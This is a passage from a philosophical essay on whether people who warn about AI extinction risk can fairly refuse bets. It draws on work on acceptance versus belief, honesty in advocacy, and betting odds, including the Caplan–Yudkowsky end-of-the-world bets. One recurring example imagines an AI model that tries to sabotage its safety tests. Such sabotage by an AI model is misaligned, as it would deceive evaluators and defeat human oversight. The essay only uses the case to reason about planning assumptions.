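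Elkin proposes instead that officials adopt the whole set of expert opinions. If one medical expert gives a treatment a 30 percent chance of working and another gives it 90, the average of 60 percent hides their disagreement and makes the treatment look more promising than the evidence does. An official should instead hold an imprecise credence whose lowest value is 30 percent and whose highest is 90. Elkin suggests that officials could then choose what to do by a cautious rule, such as maximising the lowest expected value. Their beliefs would follow the evidence, and precaution would affect only their actions.

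Juzaszek (2025), in *Doxastic Precautionary Principle as Political Encroachment*, looks for a compromise between believing on evidence alone and believing for practical reasons. He argues that lawmakers should base their beliefs only on evidence, but that political considerations can affect how much evidence a belief needs. He adapts this from a debate about knowledge, whose best-known example is Keith DeRose's story about a bank. A man who went to the bank on a Saturday two weeks ago says he knows it will be open this Saturday. In a second version, an important cheque will bounce unless he gets there in time, so he stops saying he knows and goes to make sure. DeRose stipulates that the man is equally confident in both versions.

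In the bank story, high stakes raise the amount of evidence a belief needs. For precaution to justify a belief that something is dangerous, high stakes would have to lower that amount, and Juzaszek notes that some philosophers think they can. They think, for example, that people should initially believe someone who reports sexual violence even when there is no other evidence.

The proposal is more moderate than Peterson's, since no amount of fear could replace the evidence. But it becomes strange if the evidence requirement falls far enough, because a lawmaker who thinks it 30 percent likely that a chemical causes cancer might then count as believing that it does, while thinking it more likely that it doesn't. Lawmakers could get the same protection by demanding strong evidence before they believe that a chemical is safe. They could then accept the danger as a premise and restrict the chemical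 until somebody shows that it is safe, without believing either that it is safe or that it is dangerous. In any case, the proposal doesn't help the sceptic, because it changes which confidence levels count as belief, while the lawmaker's fair price for a bet depends on the confidence level itself.

### Why a bet calls for a credence

If precaution should leave credences alone, a person can plan for a danger and decline to bet on it. The argument has four premises.

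1. A bet is an act, and people perform it in a particular context.
2. Accepting something gives a person reason to act on it only in the contexts for which they accepted it.
3. A bet pays according to what turns out to be true, so the reasons people have for accepting what they don't believe are usually absent when they bet.
4. Where those reasons are absent, people should act on their credences.

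It follows that someone who plans as if AI will be dangerous may rightly refuse to bet that it will.

Suppose an engineer is designing tests for a new AI model. She assumes that the model will try to sabotage them, because tests that can catch a saboteur will also work on an honest model. She thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it will try. The sceptic invites her to bet £100 at even odds that it will. By her own estimate she would lose £90 on average, so she should decline the bet, but she can keep the assumption.

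The sceptic might answer with Ramsey's point that every decision is a kind of bet, including the tester's decision about how to design her tests. That is fair, but her design reflects both how likely she thinks sabotage is and how much worse it would be to release a saboteur than to waste a few weeks on needless tests. In the even-money bet, she stands to win or lose the same £100, so only the probability matters.

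The third premise has exceptions. Insurance is a bet that protects the person who makes it, and a public bet can affect other people. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked whether a defence lawyer who would bet a large sum on his client's guilt was right to urge an acquittal. Stairs (2008) answered that in the United States the burden of proof falls on the state, so a lawyer can argue for acquittal with a clear conscience whatever he would bet. But if he placed the bet and the jury heard about it, he would be betraying his client, which gives him a professional reason to refuse the bet that is unrelated to the odds.

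The engineer's assumption gives her no more reason to refuse a bet *against* sabotage than to accept a bet on it. If the sceptic offers her his side of the bet at even money, she should expect to gain £90. She might refuse because she dislikes gambling or because her employer forbids it, but planning for the worst wouldn't explain her refusal.

### When "10 percent" is a working figure

People can accept a probability as well as a plain statement. Lennertz argues that people with imprecise credences often have to. Suppose someone's credence in rain runs from 10 to 80 percent. She can't multiply a range by the value of staying dry and get a single answer, so to decide by expected value she has to settle on one figure for that decision. Lennertz, developing a suggestion by the philosopher Sarah Moss, says the person accepts that figure, while her credence remains as imprecise as before.

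The choice of figure sometimes determines the decision and sometimes makes no difference. Someone wearing a $3,000 suede coat, for example, should take an umbrella whether the chance of rain is 10 percent or 80 percent.

The researcher's colleague, who puts the risk of catastrophe without a slowdown somewhere between 1 and 30 percent, is in the same position when her employer asks her to fill in a budget. The spreadsheet has room for one number, so she writes 10 percent, only for the budget. The sceptic sees it and offers her a £1 ticket on catastrophe for 8p, with the money back if there is a slowdown. If 10 percent were her credence, she should buy the ticket, for an average gain of 2p. But she could settle on 5 percent for the bet, which is also within her range, and refuse the ticket because she would lose 3p on average.

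This gives her only limited freedom, because at 5 percent she ought to be willing to sell the ticket for 8p. If she wants to refuse both to buy and to sell, she needs a rule that uses the whole range, such as Stewart's. Lennertz adds that accepting a figure outside one's range is usually irrational.

Lennertz also thinks people shouldn't switch figures constantly, because they would become too divided to plan anything. But an occasional change can be reasonable even without new evidence. Moss imagines someone whose elderly mother must move in with either her or her sister, who lives in a distant city. One evening she thinks her mother will be happier staying with her, so she refuses to trade five local bus tickets for 5,000 air miles. By morning she has had second thoughts, and refuses to trade 5,000 miles for six bus tickets. She would have gained a ticket by making both trades, but the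 question was hard and she changed her mind. A public figure who puts the risk from AI at 5 percent in spring and 20 percent in autumn may likewise have changed her mind without new evidence or any wish to deceive. That excuse is much less convincing if she changes her figure for each audience.

A person can sometimes reasonably accept a figure outside their range. In one of Lennertz's examples, you think there is a 1 to 5 percent chance that your keys are in your office, but your partner won't help you look unless you both assume it is 25 percent. If you need the help, you can reasonably accept that figure. Experts who write a joint report may do the same with an agreed figure for AI risk. People also accept round numbers because they are easy to use. Lennertz describes a hiker whose weather models put the chance of rain between 51.073 and 54.924 percent, but who works with 50. Axios observed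 that people inside AI companies sometimes say "10 percent" when they mean that they are enormously uncertain, which suggests that some published figures are working figures too.

However, a working figure can be the right one to bet on. In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) discusses Amy, who knows that her parcel has arrived if and only if the last digit of an enormous prime number is 1 or 3. She knows that the digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and that arithmetic settles which, but she hasn't done the calculation. She therefore believes that her evidence makes the parcel's arrival either certain or impossible. She doesn't believe that the probability is 50 percent, yet that is the sensible figure for her to act on.

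Lennertz's explanation is that Amy *accepts* a probability of 50 percent. He develops this in two ways, and the accepted probability is a credence in only one of them. If that version is right, a figure like "10 percent" may be both a credence and a working figure, so the sceptic can't always ask which it is. He can still ask what the speaker chose it for. Amy chose hers as the best guide she had to whether the parcel was there, so she should pay up to 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if it is. An expert who chose 20 percent so that a committee could finish its report has no such reason to bet at those odds.

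### Telling an accepter from a believer

Paglieri counts the philosopher Pascal Engel among those who deny that acceptance is independent of belief. Engel argues that acceptance rests on belief and is therefore a kind of belief. This is roughly true of the building planner, who wouldn't budget for the highest costs unless he believed they were possible. But believing that a project could cost £30,000 is no reason to bet that it will. So even if acceptance is a kind of belief, a bet on the outcome doesn't measure it.

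Paglieri thinks most of Bratman's cases don't require a separate attitude. The planner believes that very high costs are unlikely but possible, and he wants to avoid bankruptcy. That belief and that goal explain his budget, and saying that he "accepts" the highest costs only makes it sound mysterious. This is a strong objection to treating acceptance as a basic part of the mind, but it doesn't weaken the argument about betting. The planner has the same beliefs when he budgets and when he bets on the total cost. He acts differently because he wants to avoid bankruptcy, and the bet doesn't threaten him with it.

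Paglieri thinks acceptance amounts to no more than a readiness to act on something if certain conditions hold. He challenges anyone to find a case of acceptance that is neither conditional nor simply belief. Soter grants that a person who accepted something with complete success could reason and act just as a believer would, but thinks the accepter would have to do deliberately what the believer does naturally. An observer couldn't easily see the difference. If someone spends her savings, gives up her career and turns down a pension on the premise that AI will kill everyone by 2030, the sceptic may reasonably call that belief. He may also be puzzled if betting is the only thing she won't do on that premise.

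The distinction can also serve as an excuse. A speaker who announces that AI will kill everyone by 2030 could say in 2031 that this was only a planning assumption. To prevent this, speakers should say at the time what they are assuming and for what purpose, and give their actual estimate if they have one. Toxicologists do this when they publish the uncertainty factor along with the limit.

When a speaker hasn't said, their conduct gives some clues.

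| What happens | Someone who only accepts that a model is dangerous | Someone who believes it |
|---|---|---|
| The company cancels the model's release | Has no more use for the premise | Still thinks the model is dangerous |
| Tests find nothing wrong | Is not surprised, and may keep the premise | Is surprised, and looks for an explanation |
| They are tired or distracted | Tends to forget the precautions | Needs less effort to remember them |
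| A friend privately asks for their best guess | Says that it is probably safe | Says that it is probably dangerous |

The cancelled release is the most informative case, because it removes the reason for caution without providing any evidence about the model. A planner who inherits a fortune can likewise stop budgeting for the highest costs, even though the carpenter's prices haven't fallen. Surprise is useful because it is hard to suppress. Soter mentions that someone who accepts a friend's innocence while believing in his guilt may have to stifle an "oh!" when new evidence clears him. Tiredness is less informative, since people also neglect dangers they firmly believe in, for example by driving home exhausted.

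Asking for the speaker's private guess is the easiest test, but it depends on the speaker being frank. If the engineer has told her colleagues all along that she puts the chance of sabotage at 5 percent, they would expect her to refuse an even-money bet. But if she has told everyone that sabotage is certain, and mentions the 5 percent only when the sceptic offers a bet, her colleagues have good reason to ask which she believed.

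## Advocacy and the speaker's own opinion

The engineer who puts the chance of sabotage at 5 percent but tells everyone it is certain may want her colleagues to worry, and may have no planning assumption to excuse the claim. If so, she is an advocate. Advocacy is not wrong in itself, since most public warnings about AI aim to win support for something, but others can no longer tell what she thinks from what she says.

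Advocates practice honest emphasis when they choose which real risk to talk about, overstatement when they make a risk sound greater than they believe it is, and understatement when they make it sound smaller. Suppose the researcher has ten minutes with a senator. She puts the risk of extinction without a slowdown at 10 percent, and the risk that terrorists use AI to cause an equally bad disaster at 1 percent. She also expects AI to put many people out of work. If she spends the ten minutes on extinction and says the risk is 10 percent, her emphasis is honest, even though she never mentions jobs.

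Now suppose she tells the senator only about the 1 percent risk from terrorists, because she thinks he will take it more seriously. Everything she says is true. But if he would support a slowdown for any risk above 1.25 percent, he will vote against it, even though her figure for extinction would have changed his mind. So selective emphasis seems honest only if it doesn't predictably mislead listeners about something they rely on the speaker to tell them.

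### Schneider's double ethical bind

Climate scientists were arguing about this decades ago. The best-known statement of the problem comes from a 1989 *Discover* interview with Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford. Schneider later reprinted the whole passage in the American Physical Society's newsletter because people kept quoting only half of it.

He said scientists owe the public the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But they are also human beings, he said, who want to reduce the risk of a climate disaster, and for that they need public support and a lot of media coverage. He concluded that "we have to offer up scary scenarios", make simplified and dramatic statements, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance between being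 effective and being honest, and he added, "I hope that means being both."

Critics usually left out the last sentence. In the same newsletter in 1996, Julian Simon, the economist who won the bet on metal prices, quoted Schneider as saying that scientists should consider "stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon told the editor about the error but, according to Schneider, kept defending a version that was still out of context.

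Schneider explained that he had been complaining about soundbites, which leave no time for every caveat or every threat. The full passage supports him, but his wording left him open to criticism, because balancing honesty against effectiveness seems to allow a scientist to give up some honesty. He also set the standard for honesty very high. If honesty requires every caveat, no thirty-second statement can be honest. Yet the researcher can tell listeners what she thinks in about five seconds by saying "I think there's a one in ten chance this kills everyone if we don't slow down," even though she leaves out nearly all her doubts.

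His remedies are more useful than his description of the bind. He recommended metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and a range of longer writings, from editorials to books, where anyone who heard the soundbite could find the caveats. He also urged scientists to say which of their probabilities are subjective, and to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, whereas "what to do" is a choice about values. A sceptic who got all this from an AI researcher would have much less need for a bet.

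The quarrel with Simon also involved a bet. Simon had offered to bet that any trend in material human welfare would improve. Schneider and Paul Ehrlich named 15 environmental trends they were willing to bet would get worse, and Simon refused, saying that he didn't offer bets on physical conditions such as the ozone layer. Schneider thought this evasive, with some reason, since Simon had also claimed that every measure of environmental welfare had improved. But Simon's offer was about human welfare, and people can live longer even if the ozone layer thins. Simon, who was famous for demanding bets, turned this one down because it didn't match his claim, and people who warn about AI can sometimes give the same reason for refusing a bet.

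Some climate scientists have since been accused of the opposite: playing down the worst cases because they think people will act only if they have hope. RealClimate describes this accusation and calls the scientists' position a "reverse double ethical bind".

### Whether experts should assert or report

Schneider assumed that scientists first work out what is true and then decide how to present it. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values come in earlier. His argument runs as follows:

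1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses. (He means treating them as established, which goes further than adopting a premise for one purpose.)
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
4. Judging how serious a mistake would be is a value judgement, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

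Rudner argued that we should demand far more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

The third step can be written as a formula. Suppose accepting a false hypothesis does harm *A*, rejecting a true one does harm *R*, and the hypothesis has probability *p*. Accepting it is better on average when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *R*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). If wrongly calling a drug safe is 999 times as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, the scientist needs to be more than 99.9 percent sure that it is safe. If wrongly passing the buckles is four times as bad as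 wrongly scrapping them, anything more than 80 percent is enough.

Suppose that failing to announce a real AI catastrophe is 19 times as bad as announcing a false one. The same formula then sets the threshold at 1/20, or 5 percent, so the researcher, who puts the probability at 10 percent, could flatly assert that AI will kill everyone. By her own estimate, she would have a 90 percent chance of losing an even-money bet on that assertion. Rudner did not recommend this, but anyone who applies his rule to public speech will end up asserting things they think are false. Tornado forecasters can safely issue warnings at a low threshold because "tornado warning" has an official meaning, which "AI will kill everyone" lacks.

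Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner's premises. Suppose tests make it 99 percent likely that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, and the batch might be given to children or to pet monkeys. A vet might reasonably use it but a doctor shouldn't, so a scientist can't serve both by either accepting or rejecting the hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should do neither, and should instead give both of them the probability and let each decide. An AI expert's audience is equally mixed, since an investor, a senator and a student choosing a career could all use the same 10 percent probability and rightly do different things with it.

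Rudner anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses of any kind, including those about probabilities. He admitted that his view had serious difficulties, above all the lack of a satisfactory theory of how probable a given body of evidence makes a hypothesis. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about AI. The researcher can avoid part of it by saying that 10 percent is *her* credence, which she is well placed to report, but her listeners must then decide how much weight to give it.

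Like de Finetti, Jeffrey wanted the stakes of bets kept small. He compared betting odds to the mercury in a thermometer, which reliably indicates temperature within a certain range but is useless outside it, where people need other instruments. A bet on human extinction must be far outside the range in which betting odds are reliable.

Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that scientists needn't even give a probability. They can report a range, say that an outcome is possible, or state what follows from an assumption without endorsing it. His model is the guidance the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the lowest level, scientists know little about a process or can't measure it, and they may just say so. At higher levels they give an order of magnitude, then a range, and they give a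 probability only near the top. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably put extinction by AI at the lowest level, while the researcher's colleague, whose estimate is 1 to 30 percent, would put it somewhere in the middle.

The philosopher Heather Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty can also be mistaken, and that anyone who decides such a mistake wouldn't matter is making a moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can go on weakening a claim until it is as secure as "coal burns", which nobody thinks requires a moral judgement. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with Rudner about people who advise governments, partly because of how they have to communicate. The colleague, for example, might have to tick "low", "medium" or "high" on a form, and would then have to decide which mistake she would rather risk.

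Betz's method suits a long report, but in a short interview it can leave a speaker with almost nothing to say. "It is possible that AI will kill everyone" is about as certain as "coal burns", but it is compatible with both Vasco Grilo's estimate of one in ten million and Yudkowsky's of well over 90 percent. Audiences want to know where the speaker stands between those two.

### Speakers accused of hiding their fears

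Critics accuse people who warn about AI of both exaggerating and understating their fears. In the dispute over Coxon's resignation, some observers suspected Hubinger of exaggerating, while Coxon accused senior people in the industry of toning their fears down. Both accusations could be true of different speakers, or of one speaker addressing different audiences.

The charge of understatement comes mostly from people who are very worried themselves. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023) wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted all progress towards AGI to stop, but publicly backed milder measures so that politicians would take them seriously. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, under which companies promise to match more powerful models with stronger safety measures. Leahy and Alfour argued that hiding one's beliefs "in ways that predictably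 leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention.

That definition covers too much. One commenter takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it, so most people he meets believe something false about him, but he hasn't lied to them. The follow-up post *On lies and liars* includes another critic's argument that lies of omission aren't lies, because witnesses swear to tell the whole truth as well as the truth. The critic may be right about the word "lie", but courts presumably ask for the whole truth because a witness can mislead a jury by leaving things out.

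A more serious problem is that Leahy and Alfour conflated two things a person might hide, an estimate of the risk and an opinion about what to do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave rough figures to show how these can differ. He put the chance of doom at 35 percent, falling to 25 percent if the US president ordered a pause in training larger models, 5 percent with a good regulatory agency, and 3 percent with a worldwide halt to AI progress lasting at least ten years, starting with hardware. By his estimates, the agency would reduce the risk three times as much as the president's pause, so someone could be as frightened as Leahy and Alfour and still sincerely prefer regulation.

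Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano as "the loudest silence". He replied in the comments that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views, and that he often said building AI later and more slowly would be safer, usually adding that this would be costly and politically difficult. His colleague Eric Neyman objected that nobody should accuse people of bad faith without strong evidence, because afterwards it is impossible to take anything the accused say at face value. Christiano also does not seem to have hidden his estimate of the risk. Neyman mentioned that a campaign group had sent a truck around Parliament Square in London, playing a video in which Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 percent and the overall chance of doom at 50 percent.

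The evidence about people who work on policy is more troubling. A commenter who had talked to a number of them while evaluating a grant thought that many promoted regulation by talking about AI-designed bioweapons. They did consider these a real danger, but he guessed that they worried more about an AI takeover. He wouldn't call this lying unless someone asked them directly about a takeover and they gave a lower figure than they believed. Another commenter replied that this had more or less happened. At a hearing, Senator Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, how great a risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said that he didn't know, that it was a really difficult question, and that governments could take useful steps either way. The commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Someone else thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know"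 a lie.

The second view seems fairer. "I don't know" is a natural way to express an imprecise credence, and nobody in the discussion could show what Matheny's credence was. But it is an unhelpful answer from anyone who knows something. If the researcher's colleague said it to a senator, she would conceal that she had ruled out any probability below 1 percent, which might be all he needed to know to support a cheap precaution.

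Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern any of them raised was that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official replied that he was worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, starting in perhaps three years.

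Soares's other example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction, but they weren't. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a promising industry. He thought this mistake was inevitable, because people who really believed everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reports.

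This is the sceptic's reasoning again, applied to a modest demand instead of a refused bet. It is no more reliable here, because people often ask for what they think they can get. Soares admits that the episode fitted both his view and his friend's, so it doesn't show which is right. His evidence that bluntness works comes mainly from early readers of his book. Of seven national security professionals he approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The praise is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how a legislature would vote.

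His objection to one sentence is stronger. In a comment on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he criticises people who believe the danger is substantial but tell others that it deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small". Another commenter had warned that this reminds listeners of Pascal's mugging, and that many of them have learned to ignore such arguments. It also misleads them about what the speaker believes. Someone who puts the risk at 30 percent can soundly use Chappell's argument from 1 percent, because most listeners will grant its premise. But unless she adds "and I think it's 30", they will assume that the small number is her own estimate.

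### How listeners hear "possible"

Careful speakers can also leave the wrong impression because of how people interpret words. The psychologists Elke Weber and Denis Hilton found in 1990 that the numbers people put on phrases such as "a slight chance" in medical statements depended on how common and how serious the condition seemed. Those two influences are hard to separate, since the most serious illnesses tend to be rare. In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner separated them in three studies of environmental risks by varying how bad an outcome would be while keeping the event equally common. People read the same phrase as a higher probability when the outcome was worse.

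One explanation is that listeners expect tact. A doctor who says a patient will "possibly" go deaf may be softening bad news, so the patient adjusts the probability upwards. If people interpret warnings about AI the same way, "AI could possibly kill everyone" will sound more likely than "AI could possibly cause a recession", even from a speaker who thinks the recession far more likely. A sceptic may then challenge the speaker to bet at odds she never meant to suggest.

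A number removes most of that ambiguity, but speakers can shade numbers too. In a 2008 study, Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim checked 14 months of Weather Channel forecasts for 42 places in the United States. When the channel's near-term forecasts gave a chance of rain between 40 and 90 percent, it rained about as often as forecast, but the low forecasts exaggerated the chance of rain. Nate Silver, summarising the results in *The Signal and the Noise*, wrote that when the channel gave a 20 percent chance, it rained only about 5 percent of the time. Silver's explanation was that people blame the forecaster when rain spoils a picnic but hardly notice when an expected shower fails to arrive.

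It is less clear whether AI forecasters have a similar incentive. An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 60 percent can expect years of mockery if nothing happens, while one who says 1 percent will face no blame if extinction occurs, because nobody will be left. Fear of embarrassment should therefore push their estimates down, while the wish for attention pushes them up. Nobody can measure which effect is stronger, because there is no record of past extinctions to compare the forecasts with.

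### Paying people for accurate answers

Political scientists have tested the idea behind the sceptic's challenge by paying people to answer accurately. In surveys, Democrats and Republicans give very different answers to factual questions, such as how unemployment has changed under a particular president. They may believe different things, or they may be giving answers that favour their party.

*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which everyone answered such questions but only some people could earn money for correct answers. The money reduced the gap between the parties by about 55 percent in the first experiment and 60 percent in the second. Some people in the second experiment could also earn a smaller sum for saying they didn't know, and for them the gap shrank by about 80 percent. Caplan, who argued in *The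 Myth of the Rational Voter* that people are irrational about politics because their mistakes have so little effect on them, wrote that the effects of the money were so large they surprised even him.

Paying for "don't know" matters because people who are guessing otherwise have no reason to stop favouring their party. Suppose someone is evenly torn between two answers and a correct one pays $1. Either guess is worth 50 cents to him on average, so he may as well pick the one that flatters his party. If "don't know" pays 60 cents, he does better to admit his ignorance. The sceptic's bet pays the researcher's colleague for being right about whether the catastrophe happens, but not for saying that she can't narrow her range.

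Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, paid some people for correct answers in two national surveys about the economy and showed others an on-screen message stressing that accuracy mattered. According to an early summary in Washington Monthly, each treatment cut the difference between the parties' answers by about half. So people would give many of the same answers if asked seriously as they would for money, which counts against the view that only a bet can get an honest answer.

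Later results are more mixed. In July 2020, Peterson and Iyengar (2022) offered some Americans 25 cents or a dollar for each correct answer. Many of the questions were about Covid, where a wrong belief could be dangerous. The parties still disagreed about the virus when people were paid, which suggests that much of the disagreement was sincere. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying people for accuracy reduced partisan bias in judging whether political headlines were true by about 30 percent. Paying them instead to spot headlines that their political allies would like made them worse at telling true from false. Payment narrowed the partisan gap in inflation forecasts by about 70 percent.

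Payment can thus expose some insincere answers, but the gap that remains is hard to interpret. It might consist of sincere beliefs, guesses, or cheering that continues because a dollar is too little to stop it. All these experiments also relied on answers that the researchers could look up then or soon afterward.

### Money now or after the Rapture

One experiment did test people who were predicting the end of the world. Harold Camping, an American radio preacher, announced that the Rapture would come on 21 May 2011. Shortly before then, the economist Ned Augenblick and colleagues offered some of his followers a choice between $5 immediately and a larger sum, up to $500, four weeks later. Nearly all of them took the $5. Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect the Second Coming but hadn't accepted Camping's date, were generally willing to wait if offered a little more than $5.

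Someone who thought there was even a 2 percent chance that the world would carry on as normal should have valued the promise of $500 at $10, and waited. So the followers really were almost certain that it wouldn't, though they were wrong.

The experiment worked because Camping had named a day and claimed near-certainty. Someone who says that AI will definitely kill everyone by the end of 2027 could face the same choice, and it would be fair to draw conclusions from the answer. But the choice would reveal almost nothing about the researcher. With an even chance of a slowdown, her overall credence in extinction before 2030 is 6 percent. If she cared only about that risk, she would accept any sum above £106.38 in 2030 in place of £100 today, because 0.94 × £106.38 is £100. But people also want extra for waiting several years, even if they expect to live to ninety, so a sceptic who saw her ask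 for £120 couldn't tell how much of the extra £20 was due to AI.

### Arguing oneself into a belief

Payment also doesn't correct the beliefs of an advocate who has persuaded herself. For *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. They asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion and paid them for accuracy. Debaters' factual beliefs shifted towards those that suited their assigned side, and they grew more confident that their side was right. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, and when the payment was ten times larger.

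A larger payment made little difference because the debaters weren't pretending. If arguing a randomly assigned side can change what experienced debaters believe in an afternoon, years of campaigning could plausibly do more, both to people who lobby against AI regulation and to people who warn of extinction. The experiment can't show how much of anyone's current belief comes from advocacy, since most AI campaigners took up the cause because they already believed in it. Still, a campaigner who bets heavily on her own estimate shows only that she believes it now, and she could have talked herself into it through campaigning.

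### Claims with no date

Payment can in principle reveal a small probability as well as a plain answer. Suppose the sceptic asks the researcher for her credence that a particular kind of AI accident will happen by the end of next year. He promises her £100, minus £100 times the square of the difference between her stated credence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the accident happens and 0 if it doesn't. If her credence is 10 percent and she says so, she expects to receive £91. If she says 50 percent to sound alarming, she gets £75 whatever happens. She expects to earn the most by stating her true credence, and she can take part without thinking the accident likely.

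This works only if somebody can establish whether the accident happened. "AI could kill us all" has no date, so the claim would still be open if nothing had happened by 2030. The sceptic could ask about accidents that the researcher thinks would come first, but he would learn only how likely she thinks those are, and she might be exaggerating only about what follows them. None of these experiments tested an undated claim about a risk, and nobody seems to have shown that payment can separate sincere claims of that kind from insincere ones. The on-screen appeal that Prior and colleagues used hasn't been tested on such claims either, but it costs nothing to try. With the camera off, the sceptic can tell the researcher that he wants her real estimate, then compare it with what she said on television.

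## Which probability a bet offer presupposes

Suppose the researcher gives the sceptic the same 10 percent estimate in private that she gave on television. He may still want her to bet money on it. The natural offer is an end-of-the-world bet like Caplan's, in which the sceptic pays first.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

The sceptic gives the worried person a sum now, and she repays a larger sum on an agreed date if humanity is still alive. If it isn't, she has had the money to spend in the meantime.

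Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms of a bet agreed in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In April 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI. Caplan paid $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, also adjusted for inflation, on the same date. Caplan described these as the terms Yudkowsky had accepted, but said that doubling his money in under four years was a much better deal for him.

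How much better depends on the break-even probability, the credence at which a bet is worth neither taking nor refusing. Suppose the worried person receives *A* now and must repay *B*, in real terms, after *T* years. At a real interest rate of *r*, a debt of *B* due in *T* years is equivalent to *B*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today. If her credence in extinction before then is *p*, she expects to have to pay with probability 1 − *p*. She should take the bet if what she receives is worth more than what she expects to repay:

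*A* > (1 − *p*) × *B* / (1 + *r*)^*T*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *A*(1 + *r*)^*T* / *B*

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the break-even probability. The formula assumes that *A* is worth the same to her whether or not the world ends, which requires her to spend it before the world would end.

At 5 percent interest, Yudkowsky's $100 would grow to about $189 in 13 years, so his break-even probability was 1 − 189/200, or about 6 percent. Colbourn's $250 would grow to about $299 in 3.7 years, so his was 1 − 299/500, or about 40 percent.

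| Real interest rate | Break-even for Yudkowsky | Break-even for Colbourn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 percent | 35 percent | 46 percent |
| 5 percent | 6 percent | 40 percent |
| 10 percent | Below zero | 29 percent |

If the break-even probability is below zero, even someone certain that AI is harmless should take the money, because they could invest it, repay the debt and keep the difference. For Yudkowsky's bet, this happens at any interest rate above about 5.5 percent. Caplan knew this and described the bet as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

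The same promise to double the money therefore tests very different opinions. Suppose that in 2017 the researcher already put the risk of extinction before 2030 at 10 percent. On Yudkowsky's terms, she would have received $100 and repaid an average of $180, worth about $95 at the time, so she should have accepted. On Colbourn's terms, she would receive $250 and repay an average of $450, worth about $376 today. She would lose about $126 on average, so she should refuse. If she allows for an even chance of a slowdown, her estimate of the risk falls to 6 percent and Colbourn's terms are even worse for her.

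The sceptic could offer her better terms. At 10 percent, she should be willing to take $250 now and repay up to $333 in 2030. Someone who thought there was no risk should be willing to repay up to $299, so her opinion about AI adds only about $33 to the amount. The interest rate matters nearly as much. If she repays $333, her break-even probability is 13 percent at an interest rate of 4 percent and 7 percent at a rate of 6 percent, which makes a prepaid bet that runs for years a poor way to measure a small probability.

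The bet also reveals little about what the sceptic believes. Had Caplan left his $250 invested until 2030, he would have had about $299 if the world survived and no use for the money if it didn't. The bet pays him $500 if the world survives, so he gains by taking it even if he secretly thinks extinction is 90 percent likely, as long as he wouldn't have spent the money before 2030 and he trusts Colbourn to pay.

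### What Yudkowsky's bets say about his opinion

Yudkowsky is famous for being nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but he accepted a bet that required a credence of only about 6 percent. In a comment on Caplan's original post, he explained that he had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, one against the Go-playing program AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning his. He asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, hoping to exploit this record. He stressed that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

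The economist Scott Sumner commented that, apart from the publicity, the bet was just a loan. That seems right, since repaying $200 on $100 after 13 years means borrowing at about 5.5 percent a year. Another reader, Ted Sanders, thought the main uncertainty was whether both men or their estates would remember to settle the bet.

The agreement is also narrower than "the end of the world" suggests. Yudkowsky loses to Caplan if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI has taken control of everything else. He also loses if people deliberately end the world with an AI they control.

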